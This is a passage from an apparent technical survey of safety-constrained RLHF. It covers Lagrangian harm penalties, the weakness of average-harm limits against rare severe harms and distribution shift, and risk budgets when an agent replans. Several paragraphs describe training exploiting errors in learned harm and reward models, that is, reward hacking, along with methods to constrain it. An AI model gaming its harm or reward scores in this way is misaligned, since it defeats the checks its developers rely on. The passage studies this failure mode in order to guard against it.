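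maximize E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where d adds a safety margin. They use the Lagrangian method, with an adjustable price λ on harm:

E[R(x, y)] − λ (E[C(x, y)] + d).

Dai and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately. The judges agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. After three rounds of training, human judges rated 2.45% of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to the test prompts as harmful, down from 53.08%, and also found the model more helpful. The method, which uses an adjustable penalty, did better than training with any of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nevertheless returns to a fixed penalty.

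C is a graded score, so a limit on its average lets many very safe responses offset a few terrible ones. If a model's responses score −1 in 99% of cases and +50 in the other 1%, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero even though one response in a hundred is extremely harmful. If C were instead 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, a limit on its average would limit the probability of harm, just as a commitment does.

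The average also runs over prompts, so a language model can offset harmful answers about weapons with especially safe answers about cooking. If questions about weapons are more common in use than in training, the average harm in use may exceed the limit. A provider whose commitment holds only on average over its prior has the same problem when the prior is wrong. Developers could set a separate limit for each kind of prompt, but they would have to know in advance which kinds matter.

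Moreover, the limit applies to a learned score, and training can exploit errors in that score just as it exploits errors in a reward model. The harm models that Dai and colleagues used in the three rounds classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test responses correctly. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the same harm model for training and evaluation, so its test scores may not reveal that model's errors. A developer could train several harm models and require the limit to hold under each, as in the every-hypothesis condition for commitments, but this wouldn't catch an error they all share.

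*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its harm limit, and replaces Safe RLHF's constraint with one that must hold with high confidence. Under this rule, a model with an average harm score of −0.1 and a margin of error of 0.2 would not pass. This protects against chance errors in measuring the average, but not against mistakes in the harm model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores and so deals with rare cases more directly. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm as the model generates text.

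*IR³* (2026) also applies a constraint to reward hacking itself. It divides the learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects hacking, then limits the average of the second part with an adjustable penalty. Liu and colleagues tested their game between a policy and an adversary on the Safe RLHF problem, using a language model with 70 million parameters. They measured whether the objective converged, and that objective depends on the same learned scores for helpfulness and harm.

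### How much of the theory carries over

Averages, minimums, penalties for uncertainty and constraints with a multiplier all have direct counterparts in work on language models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe ensembling as widely used. Regret has received attention more recently. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains for low regret under uncertainty about the reward and compares the results with five-model ensembles.

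Developers can learn about the reward through repeated rounds of RLHF, but this process doesn't include a plan for what each round may reveal, as lookahead planning would. The constraints used in training are also weaker than the gate robot's commitment, because they usually limit an average score rather than the probability of an outcome.

None of these language-model methods revises a plan midway, as CCIL does. Safe RLHF covers only conversations with a single prompt and response, so it has no later step at which to revise the plan. An agent working through a long task, however, may need to revise its plan. Suppose it has promised that its chance of deleting an important file is at most 1%. If it applied a fresh 1% limit every time it replanned, the total risk could exceed 1%. Under CCIL's rule, each new plan could carry no more risk from that point on than the plan it replaced.
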